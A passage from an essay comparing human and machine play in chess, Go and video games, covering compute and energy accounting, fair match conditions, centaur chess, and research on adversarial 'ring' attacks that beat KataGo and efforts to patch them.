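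In chess, a machine can now play at the level of a world champion on less energy than a human brain uses. EvilNalu's Raspberry Pi draws about one watt and needed around ten minutes for a 60-move game at that level. That is about 0.2 watt-hours, whereas a grandmaster's brain uses about 100 watt-hours in a five-hour game.

Including training changes the totals again. Training KataGo took the equivalent of one V100 graphics card running for more than 10,000 days. At 300 watts, that is about 72,000 kilowatt-hours, while the brain of a player who studies for 10,000 hours uses 200 kilowatt-hours. But Braun trained his chess network in two and a half days on eight home graphics cards, which at full power would use about 106 kilowatt-hours, roughly half as much as the player's brain.

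None of these figures is complete. Braun's leaves out the earlier training runs that taught him which methods worked, and the player's leaves out the teachers and earlier masters whose games the player studied. It is also unclear how to divide the training computation among games, because anyone can copy a trained network onto a thousand computers, while every new human player has to learn from the beginning. The comparison can favour either side depending on what we count, so the machine's greater use of computation can count against a win only if we specify the unit and what the total includes.

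### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Differences in computation also complicate contests between two machines. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. That score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Each side had one minute a move, but AlphaZero ran on four of Google's TPU chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of an ordinary computer.

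Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many positions as AlphaZero, but AlphaZero's chips, called TPUs, could do roughly a hundred times as much arithmetic. AlphaZero's supporters could therefore say that Stockfish had more computation, and its critics could say the reverse. Giving both engines the same hardware would not have settled the matter, because TPUs are built for the large, regular calculations in a neural network and would have been nearly useless to Stockfish 8. AlphaZero, in turn, would have been very slow on ordinary processors.

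Critics also objected to Stockfish's settings. It had exactly one minute for each move, so it couldn't save time for difficult positions, and it had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already searched. The Stockfish project later found that too little of this memory can lower the program's rating by up to 95 Elo points. The project's tests used a different version of Stockfish and different time limits, but they make it plausible that the small memory explained a good part of AlphaZero's 100-point lead.

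In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a larger match, with three hours a side, extra time after each move and much more memory for Stockfish. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839, a lead of about 52 Elo points. It also outscored Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's time. So the critics were probably right that the settings of the first match inflated AlphaZero's score, but those settings did not account for the whole result.

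When it is unclear which comparison is fair, researchers can report several. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives the results of three matches between KataGo and ELF OpenGo. In the first, each engine had 1,600 search steps a move. In the second, each had nine seconds a move, enough for ELF to do 16,000 steps. For the third, the researchers changed a setting so that ELF could do the same work in 7.5 seconds, and cut KataGo's time to match.

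Stockfish's developers responded to the success of neural networks by adding a small one that runs well on ordinary processors. In the project's tests, Stockfish 12, the first version with a network, gained about 175 points over its predecessor at the same time limit. Leela has since won several tournaments ahead of Stockfish, as Monroe and colleagues report, but Stockfish is still generally considered the stronger engine.

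### If computation were unlimited

With unlimited computation, any player who knew the rules could play perfectly by using minimax. A program a beginner wrote in an afternoon would then do as well as Stockfish, and we would learn nothing about either from a match between them.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained networks to play small-board Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation until the networks played perfectly, and then stopped rising. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven.

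Checkers is the largest popular game that researchers have solved, and it is a draw with perfect play. It has about 5 × 10^20 positions, too many to examine one by one. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues worked backward from the end of the game to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and forward from the start until each line of play they needed reached one of those positions. They announced the result in 2007, after 18 years of work. Anyone who consults their results while playing can avoid losing to any opponent, even with no talent for checkers.

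Draws make scores uninformative well before play is perfect. In 1992 the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley, beat Schaeffer's program Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In chess, 89% of 402 games from the finals of a leading engine championship were draws, according to rebel13.nl. Those games were played on powerful computers with long time limits. The Stockfish project often starts its test games from lopsided openings to get more wins and losses. In games of about a minute a side, Stockfish 17 was 72 rating points ahead of Stockfish 14 from ordinary openings and 164 points ahead from lopsided ones.

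Even a perfect player might not be the best at beating people. Minimax treats all drawing moves as equal, although some lead to positions where a person is much more likely to make a mistake. A perfect checkers program that chose among drawing moves at random could draw many games that a weaker program would have won by choosing moves that people find difficult to answer.

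## Which memory aids and playing conditions make a contest fair?

Besides computation, a human and a machine can differ in what they may look up, how fast they can act and how tired they get. Canaan, Salge and colleagues sort such differences into seven kinds in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019). They start from a view common in sport, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. Weightlifting can fairly favour strong people, for example, but a chess match would be unfair if the physically stronger player got better pieces.

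Two of the examples below come from video games. In StarCraft II, players build and command armies in real time. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight each other across a map.

| Kind of fairness | What both sides would share | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same information, in the same form | AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, at first saw the whole map at once |
| Output | The same ways of acting, at the same speed | OpenAI's Dota 2 program chose its targets without moving a mouse |
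| Experience | The same amount of practice | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days |
| Knowledge | The same facts compiled by other people | Deep Blue had an opening book |
| Compute | The same computing power | Deep Blue had 480 chess chips |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | Kasparov lost his concentration in 1997 |
| Common sense | The same knowledge of the wider world | People can guess that a dragon is dangerous and a coin is worth collecting |

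Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest is possible only against a system that is essentially a flesh-and-blood human. They argue that any attempt to equalize the conditions fails if taken far enough. We could give the human notes, then a spare board, then an engine, until the same program chose the moves for both sides. Or we could take away every technique of the machine's that looks unfair, but since everything a computer does amounts to following instructions, it would be left unable to play.

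They are probably right, but contests between people are not fair on all seven counts either. Sports bodies sort athletes by weight and ban certain drugs, while a chess player who knows more openings or copes better with stress counts as the better player. A match can still be good evidence for a claim if only factors relevant to that claim decide the result.

### Is an opening book memory or a set of notes?

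*Article 11* of FIDE's laws of chess forbids players during a game to use notes, sources of information or advice, or to analyse on another board. But an engine may carry an opening book and endgame tablebases.

Collections much larger than Deep Blue's book of about 4,000 positions are now available. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) lists databases of several million games, a service that stores the results of its users' engine analysis, and a Chinese database that scores the possible moves in each opening.

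A tablebase gives the perfect result and move for every position it covers. A program builds it backward from checkmate, much as Schaeffer's team solved checkers endings. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. About 420 trillion legal positions have exactly seven. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial set for eight pieces, which takes up about 69 terabytes. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file block each other's way. These make up only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that arise in real games. In the 2026 forum thread *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, syzygy, a programmer who has written software to build a complete set, says it would need 1.5 to 2 petabytes, more than 20 times as much as the partial set.

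No player could work out some of this knowledge during a game. In one position from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, the only way to draw is to move a bishop into the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and anyone can now look it up in the partial set.

One can argue that the engine's files are its memory. Grandmasters also play their first moves from memory, and much of what they remember is other people's work, or an engine's. In a game he lost in the 2004 world championship match, Kramnik relied too much on engine analysis he had prepared at home, according to a commentary quoted in *Diversifying AI* (2023). The engine had initially judged the position as winning for him. He broke no rule, because he had memorized the analysis.

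The engine's opening book and tablebases can also be seen as reference works that the human is not allowed to consult. Unlike human memory, a file stays the same under pressure, and the engine's owner can easily copy the book into another engine. The comparison with memory is weakest for tablebases, since nobody could memorise hundreds of trillions of positions.

I don't need a philosophical answer to judge a match, and neither does an organiser.

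Memory and notes are hard to distinguish in a computer because it stores both as data. Canaan and colleagues count both trained neural networks and opening books as compiled knowledge. If an engine had to give up its opening book, it would be hard to justify letting AlphaZero keep a network that had learned openings from millions of games. Testing whether an engine still wins without such files is easier than deciding which ones it should be allowed to keep.

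### How much do the files matter?

Early engines could go wrong as soon as their opening book ran out. *Comparing Typical Opening Move Choices Made by Humans and Chess Engines* reports that a prototype of Deep Blue lost to Fritz 3 in 1995 after making its crucial mistake just as it left its book. In 1997 the book supplied the knight sacrifice in game 6, which contributed directly to one of Deep Blue's two wins over Kasparov. Tablebases can have had little effect on either win, because Kasparov resigned game 2 with 20 pieces still on the board and game 6 with 23.

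Modern engines depend much less on opening books. AlphaZero found its own openings through self-play. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains that games in a leading engine championship start from lopsided openings, so the engines cannot rely on a book to choose their first moves. Many of the Stockfish project's test games also start this way. Those results only compare engines with each other, but odds games provide some evidence about play against people. Standard opening theory is of little use when a knight is missing from the start, and Leela still beat Caruana and Nakamura heavily, although its operators could have prepared openings for those games too.

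Shuffled starting positions would be a cleaner test. In Chess960, the organisers randomly choose one of 960 arrangements for the pieces behind the pawns, so a book of 4,000 positions would hold about four for each. But shuffling also makes the human's memorised openings useless, so it could help either side. To measure the effect, a champion could play an engine in two long matches, one from shuffled positions and one from the normal position. The engine would need to be slowed down enough to make the games close, because at full speed it would probably win nearly every game in both matches.

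### Giving the human an engine

Organisers can also make a contest fairer by letting people use the machine's aids. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) describes his 1998 match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had a computer with a chess engine and a database of a few million games, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to be sure of this, though an aid that catches blunders should give more help to the player who makes more of them.

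Freestyle tournaments allowed any kind of help. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated just under 1400), won a large one in 2005. In the final they won 2.5–1.5 against a Russian grandmaster and his colleague, who was rated above 2600 and also used computers, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, divided the analysis between them, and compared different engines' evaluations on three computers. In the third game of the final they played a prepared opening, which Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, with a pawn move he had found in a correspondence game. Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to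 a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for that conclusion. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the same team scored four points out of eight and finished 54th of 112 in the main event of the sixth tournament, two years later. An engine running on 32 processors came first without human help. About half the participants let their engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten who qualified for the final. Human supervision therefore did not visibly improve the chance of qualifying, though the players who left it to the engine may have had better hardware.

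Other evidence suggests that people still helped. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) report in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams consistently won the eight tournaments of this series, which ended in 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares play in these tournaments with games between engines from the same years, using Stockfish 4 as the judge. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose Stockfish's moves, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by smallest errors. Some of those entries were engines playing alone, so the human contribution is hard to isolate.

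Shoresh and Loewenstein tested simulated human-machine teams. Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, stood in for a person rated about 1900, and its partner was a Leela network playing without search. When they suggested different moves, a third program chose between them. In a team whose partners were nearly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 40% against Stockfish and Leela alone scored 35%. Together they scored 54% when the third program had learned from experience which partner's move to choose.

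The advantage shrank as Leela got stronger. In the two most unequal teams, no method that a real team could use did better than Leela alone. A method that simulated the rest of the game with full knowledge of the opponent still did better, so the weaker partner had some valuable moves to offer, but they were too rare for the other methods to pick out.

### Does a human still add anything?

Correspondence players have days to choose a move and may use engines, databases and tablebases. Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship in 2022, gives an example of what a person could contribute before neural-network engines became dominant. In one of his games, the engines of the time recommended castling, which led to a drawn ending despite an extra pawn. He found a rook move that led to a winning ending too many moves ahead for the engines to calculate.

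Such chances have become rare. According to *32nd iccf wc statistics*, a forum post, 119 of the 136 games in the final that Edwards won were draws, and one player lost 13 of the other 17. The Spectator reports that this player seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Without his games, the share of draws rises from 88% to 97%. The Spectator found only one ordinary decisive game among the remaining 120. One of Edwards's two wins came from an opponent's clerical error.

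In the 28th championship, 87% of games were draws, but the winner, Leonardo Ljubicic, still won four of his 16 games. He told an interviewer that success depended on feeding the computer more good ideas than one's opponent did (The Washington Times, 2016). By late 2025, about 98% of games in many tournaments were draws, according to *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025).

Edwards thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre for a long time in positions with locked pawns. He tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov. The rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and his plan would have taken longer than that, so he had to try something else and the game was drawn.

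A high share of draws does not prove that people add nothing. All the players might add about the same amount, or the engines might play so well that better ideas no longer change the result. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes augmentation, where a person does better with an engine than without one, from synergy, which requires

team's score > the higher of (human's score alone, engine's score alone).

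Engines clearly help people play better. Showing that a human partner also improves on the engine alone in correspondence chess today would require entering the same engine with and without a human, on the same hardware and with the same time. The recent results give little reason to expect much difference. The review suggests that people now contribute by selecting, configuring and tuning engines rather than by choosing moves, so skill at ordinary chess predicts success less well than it used to.

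### Nerves, fatigue and preparation

Even the best players make serious mistakes under pressure. In the ninth game of the world championship match in December 2026, both players ran very short of time. The champion, Gukesh, was close to losing when the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, blundered on move 32 and let him equalise, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026).

Canaan and colleagues quote Ke Jie as saying that psychological factors were possibly "the weakest part of human beings". Programmers could offset this disadvantage by making an engine make random mistakes in tense positions, but that would defeat the purpose of building the best player they can.

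Organisers can reduce fatigue by scheduling rest days or giving the human extra time, as they did for Shin against KataGo. The result is then a better measure of a person's best play, but a worse measure of how they would do in an ordinary tournament.

Preparation is easier to equalise. Canaan and colleagues suggest that if engineers can tune a machine for a particular opponent, as IBM did for Kasparov, it would be fair to let that opponent study many of the machine's games and perhaps its source code. Surprise can matter even to players who have their own engines. When Nickel met the 32-processor engine in the fifth round in 2007, he was confused because he could not tell whether a person was choosing its moves. He expected its rivals to prepare for it before the final.

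### AlphaStar's camera and its speed

Physical speed can decide the result of a video game, but it hardly matters in slow games of chess or Go. A person placed AlphaGo's stones, and Canaan and colleagues doubt that a robot arm would have made the match fairer.

OpenAI gave its Dota 2 program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a person's. Critics still objected that the program received the health and attack strength of every visible unit as numbers, while people have to click on the units one at a time. They also objected that it interrupted spells and coordinated attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people, so the delay alone did not make its actions humanlike.

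AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. It could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from both people and programs. A human player sees only part of the map at a time and has to keep moving the camera. DeepMind then changed AlphaStar so that it had to move the camera too, and this version lost a public game to MaNa in January 2019. The change may have contributed to the loss, but this was only one game, and MaNa already had experience playing against an earlier version.

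The main criticism of AlphaStar's private matches was that it was too efficient at controlling many units at once. A player who can direct every soldier perfectly in a fight may win with a poor plan. DeepMind later tightened the limits, and the version it presented in October 2019 used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in five seconds, not counting repeats. It still ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. That ranking is better evidence of good decisions than the private matches were, although a program can still click more precisely than a person.

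Canaan and colleagues also report that Haomiao Huang defended the original version, arguing that AlphaStar was meant to help solve real-world problems, so it was good that it exploited its advantages. His argument is reasonable if the claim is that the methods are useful, but it does not establish whether AlphaStar has a better grasp of strategy than MaNa.

### Choosing conditions to fit the claim

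| Claim | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|
| The engine is the stronger player as people normally use it | It keeps its files and usual hardware, the human can study its games, and nobody changes it during the match |
| The engine plays well without stored analysis | It has no book or tablebases, and games start from shuffled positions |
| The program makes better decisions in a video game | It has a human camera view, reaction time and rate of action |
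| A person improves on an engine | The same engine plays with and without the person, on the same hardware and with the same time |
| No opponent can reliably beat the engine | Opponents can practise against a copy for as long as they like |

It was fair for Deep Blue to use its opening book in the 1997 match if the aim was to find the stronger player. Its team's changes to the program between games and Kasparov's lack of Deep Blue games to study were more serious problems. A match without the book would instead have tested how well the machine could play without its team's preparation.

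In April 2019 OpenAI's program beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one team beat it ten times in a row.

A contest meant to show that a machine could replace people at some task doesn't need to slow the machine down or take away its files, since an employer would want it to be fast and to have that information. Cost matters more, because, as Canaan and colleagues point out, even superhuman performance is impractical for this purpose if the machine costs several times as much as hiring a person.

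## Can a human win show that an engine is not superhuman?

Some human wins against engines have come from a method that people can repeat, unlike Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo. Chess players had such methods until about twenty years ago, and a strong amateur Go player used one to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games.

### Anti-computer chess

Anti-computer play exploited the limited search depth of classical chess engines. The human locked the pawns together, leaving few captures to calculate, and then carried out a slow plan whose effect lay beyond the engine's search depth.

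Kasparov beat X3D Fritz in 45 moves in the third game of their drawn match in November 2003. Most of the pawns were locked, and the engine moved its pieces back and forth while he slowly broke through on one side of the board.

Steering for locked pawns had never been a reliable method. Kasparov also tried it in game 2 against Deep Blue, and lost. It stopped working as engines searched further and programmers improved them to avoid locked positions or evaluate them better. The human also had to keep the position closed for dozens of moves without a tactical mistake, which became nearly impossible against stronger engines.

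### Training a program to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for a weakness in KataGo by training an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to beat one particular opponent, whether or not it is good play in general. The opponent was the strongest KataGo network of the time, and it was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. Their program, the adversary, could run this network on any position but could not read the numbers inside it, which is no more access than anyone with a copy of an engine has.

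The training resembled self-play, with two changes. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since learning from KataGo's would have trained it to imitate KataGo. Its search used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's replies.

A new network with random settings loses almost every game to a strong engine, so the researchers first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they switched to a later version. Once it could beat the newest version, they gradually raised KataGo's search to 131,072 visits a move.

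The first weakness Wang and colleagues found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo was using, stones left on the board count as alive even if they clearly could not escape capture. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, so KataGo got no points for that territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed anyway, and the adversary won 99.9% of games this way. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the same adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

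They repeated the training against the patched engine, and this time the adversary found something much more serious.

### How the ring attack works

A liberty is an empty point next to a group of stones, and a player captures a group by filling its last liberty. In the simplified position below, X marks KataGo's stones, O marks the attacker's, and *a* and *b* mark empty points.

```
. . O O O O O . .
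. O X X X X X O .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X O a O X b .
. O X O O O X O .
. O X X X X X O .
. . O O O O O . .
```

KataGo's 16 stones form a closed ring with only one liberty, at *b*. If the attacker moves next, a stone at *b* captures the whole ring. If KataGo moves next, a stone at *a* captures the eight stones inside and saves the ring.

To reach a position like this, the attacker places a small group in an area KataGo controls. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that link up into a ring. The attacker then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling its liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late.

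KataGo's search would normally find a capture one move away, as in the diagram, so the attacker has to make the ring impossible to save several moves before capturing it. In a sample of 25 games that the adversary won against KataGo with 10 million visits a move, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture. In games against KataGo with much less search, the average was 6.4.

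For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered a plausible explanation in a comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a line or a branching shape, but around a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as much safer than it is.

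Changing a single stone to break the closed ring often corrects KataGo's evaluation, even when the change barely affects who should win, which is good evidence that the ring matters. Wu was more than 70% confident that his explanation was broadly right. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so self-play did little to train the network in a better way of counting.

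### More search helped, but not enough

The adversary, using 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096, far more than is needed for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and fewer than 2% as many games.

| KataGo's visits a move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
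| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 10 million visits per move, KataGo searched nearly 17,000 times as much as the adversary, and each move at that setting takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. The adversary's 72% win rate comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% would be remarkable.

Deeper search made KataGo harder to fool. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had made the losing mistake. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. In chess, deeper search had gradually made anti-computer play ineffective, but KataGo's adversary could respond to deeper search by hiding the danger further ahead.

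### Other engines and a human attacker

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (about 6%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (about 4%). Both engines were playing at settings the researchers consider superhuman. These win rates are low for an attack but very high for a weak player. The adversary was also using KataGo's network to predict both opponents' replies, which must have led to many wrong predictions.

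The human results are better evidence that the engines share the weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest opponent available on the online Go server KGS. That result is consistent with any true win rate from 68% to almost 100%, by the once-in-40 standard applied earlier to match scores.

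Pelrine also won after giving the bot three, five and nine extra stones. A professional who received nine stones would beat practically anyone, human or machine. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several engines, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

These wins required skill. The LessWrong post gives short instructions for the attack but warns that most readers probably could not carry it out. Its author estimates from American Go records that Pelrine is about amateur 6 dan, and compares that to an international master in chess.

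### Why the results form a cycle

The adversary plays Go very badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The researchers also let the public play it on KGS for a month, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

The results therefore form a cycle:

novice beats adversary → adversary beats KataGo → KataGo beats professionals → professionals beat novice.

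These results are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Elo ratings cannot represent that. The adversary's 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over this KataGo network. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* estimates the network's rating, with 4,096 visits, at about 5,120 on the scale used for professionals, so the adversary's rating would be about 5,740. The best human was rated 3,845. By the Elo formula, that player should score less than one point in 50,000 games against the adversary, but a novice can beat it.

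Elo ratings still predict results well among players who win in the ordinary way. The formula fails here because the adversary's wins depend on a mistake that KataGo makes and a novice does not. The adversary gives up most of the board while it prepares the capture, so an opponent who keeps the ring safe wins easily.

The cycle also shows a limit of self-play. In theory, an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo learned from positions that copies of itself produced, and nothing in training led those copies to set this trap.

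### Three attempts to fix it

A human beginner needs only one explanation to stop falling for the attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of making an engine equally hard to fool. They trained new adversaries against each defence to look for another way to beat the engine.

Wu had already started defending KataGo by training it on hand-picked positions. In December 2022 he spent several hours choosing ring positions, and KataGo began about 0.08% of its training games from them, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer win a game when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. But after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the new network at 4,096 visits.

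A new ring attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers also found a "gift" attack that did not use a ring. It led KataGo to give up two stones to capture one back, although the rule against repeating a position made the recapture illegal. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but was much less effective against deeper search.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 of its test games. But Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary to use a larger, longer ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The retraining took 293 days of computation on one V100 graphics card, compared with more than 41,000 for the KataGo network it beat.

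The researchers also trained a copy of the 2022 network through nine rounds. In each round, the engine played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved engine. The engine quickly learned to beat each adversary, but the final one, which it had not trained against, still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

As a further check, the team trained another adversary without access to the earlier rounds. It won 81% of games when the engine had 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So the rounds of training gave the engine some protection, but they also made it slightly weaker in ordinary play. It was about 107 Elo points below the original, though still far above any human.

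If convolution caused the error, another design might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine around a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained it from scratch through self-play. With 65,536 visits a move, it won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, Ryan Li played the flying dagger, the long opening pattern that Shin later used against KataGo. Li agreed to avoid it in their second game, and the engine won. An adversary using a ring attack beat this engine in 78% of games.

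| Engine | Attack's wins at 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023, hand-picked positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023, more positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024, more positions | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | — | 78% at 65,536 |

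Each row uses an adversary trained against that row's engine, and the amount of training varies, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not show that KataGo got worse. The results do rule out a simple form of Wu's explanation, in which convolution is the only cause. Wu had written that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The results don't refute his point about rare positions, because the transformer also learned from self-play games in which large rings were presumably rare. A deeper transformer or a different training method might still solve the problem.

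*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that the defences made new attacks harder to find. They also made the attacks harder for a person to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts with one ring attack to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Using the larger ring, he beat it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He could make the gift attack work only against KataGo without search. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's online collection of games, the gift attack needs more precision as visits increase.

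### How do current networks do?

The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024. KataGo released a stronger type of network the same month, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because their software would have needed substantial changes. In the January 2025 revision of their paper, they mention ResTNet, another group's network that combines convolution with a transformer. It handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it was still vulnerable.

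KataGo has kept training since then and added support for transformers in 2026. No one seems to have published an attempt to train a new adversary against its 2026 networks, so the current win rate is unknown. The earlier results give reason to expect that a new attack would succeed, since one did against every defended engine the team tested, but they give less reason to expect that a person could carry it out reliably.

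Shin's match that July is little help here because he did not rely on the ring attack. The attack may no longer have worked well enough, or he may have wanted to win with ordinary play.

### Was KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes one side of the dispute. If strong amateurs can beat the best engine nearly every time, it seems odd to say that the engine plays better than any human. One commenter objected that the title was misleading because finding the winning strategy took a large amount of computation. The reply was that chess players also prepare with computers, and someone who beat Magnus Carlsen with an opening idea from an engine would still have beaten Carlsen.

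That reply is right about who won. Pelrine had to remember the method, adapt it to each game and carry it out, and no rule forbids surrounding an opponent's ring of stones. But his wins do not show that KataGo was weaker than people in ordinary play. Before the attack became known, professionals had no comparable way to beat it.

People often describe the weakness instead as a narrow blind spot in a far stronger player. Wu partly supported this description when he wrote that the failure is specific to large rings and very rare in normal games. However, he did not use this to defend the word "superhuman". He also did not treat the problem as specific to KataGo, since he had tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and another engine by hand, and all three badly misjudged the same kind of position.

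A position's rarity in normal games is also a poor guide to how often an opponent can produce it on purpose. The adversary won 97 games out of 100 by creating a situation that arises in fewer than one normal game in 1,000. The blind spot concerns only one type of shape, but it decided almost every game against an opponent that targeted it. Its narrowness also suggests that it should be easy to fix, but so far it has not been.

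Much of the disagreement is about which opponents count. KataGo was superhuman in 2022 if the word means that it could beat the best humans in ordinary play on even terms, but not if it means that no human could reliably beat it. What counts as ordinary play can also change. If people played KataGo for money every week, every player would soon learn the ring attack, and an engine that kept losing to it could hardly be called the best player in that competition.

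Tseng and colleagues offer a more precise term for the stricter standard, "human-robust". An engine fails this standard if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand some of the engine's decisions to a person of ordinary skill who, without hindsight, would consistently turn losses into wins. None of the engines they tested met the standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment would save the ring almost every time.

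Comparing a frozen engine with a human champion is also slightly unfair to the engine. A professional who lost a huge group to this trick would watch for it in the next game, but KataGo's network stays the same until its developers release a new one, so an attacker can keep using the same method. For someone choosing an engine to rely on, however, this inability to adapt is a real weakness and should count against the engine.

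The claim that people can reliably beat KataGo has become less certain since 2022. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, but that was before KataGo trained on ring positions. His published win against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits followed two failures, so it shows that he could beat the network, but not that he could do so most of the time. The adversarial programs' results are much stronger evidence that the network still had an exploitable weakness, but they don't show how reliably a person could exploit it.

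### What the winner has shown

A repeatable win disproves the claim that no opponent can reliably beat the engine. If the same method works against other engines, as the ring attack did, the weakness probably comes from something the engines share. A repeatable win also shows that an engine's estimate of its own chances can be badly wrong. KataGo's estimate of a 99% chance of winning was reasonable for the kinds of games it had trained on, but the attacker was playing a different kind.

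A human win shows much less about the winner than about the engine. Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won, while Shin received two stones from KataGo and won two games out of three. If handicaps added up, Pelrine would be about eleven stones stronger than Shin, the best player in the world. The two men faced different versions of KataGo, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Pelrine won by exploiting a weakness in KataGo that Shin does not have.

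The win also does not show that people could have found the weakness unaided. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited it. They found it by training an adversarial program for the equivalent of about six years on one V100 graphics card, and Pelrine learned the method from that program's games.

Further games help distinguish an exploit from greater strength. A player who is stronger than KataGo should also beat the professionals whom KataGo beats, but the adversary cannot even beat novices. A stronger player should also keep most of the advantage after the engine's developers fix one mistake. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% to almost zero after KataGo trained on ring positions, and KataGo's ordinary play had not become weaker.

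## Do contests of intellect reduce to contests between algorithms?

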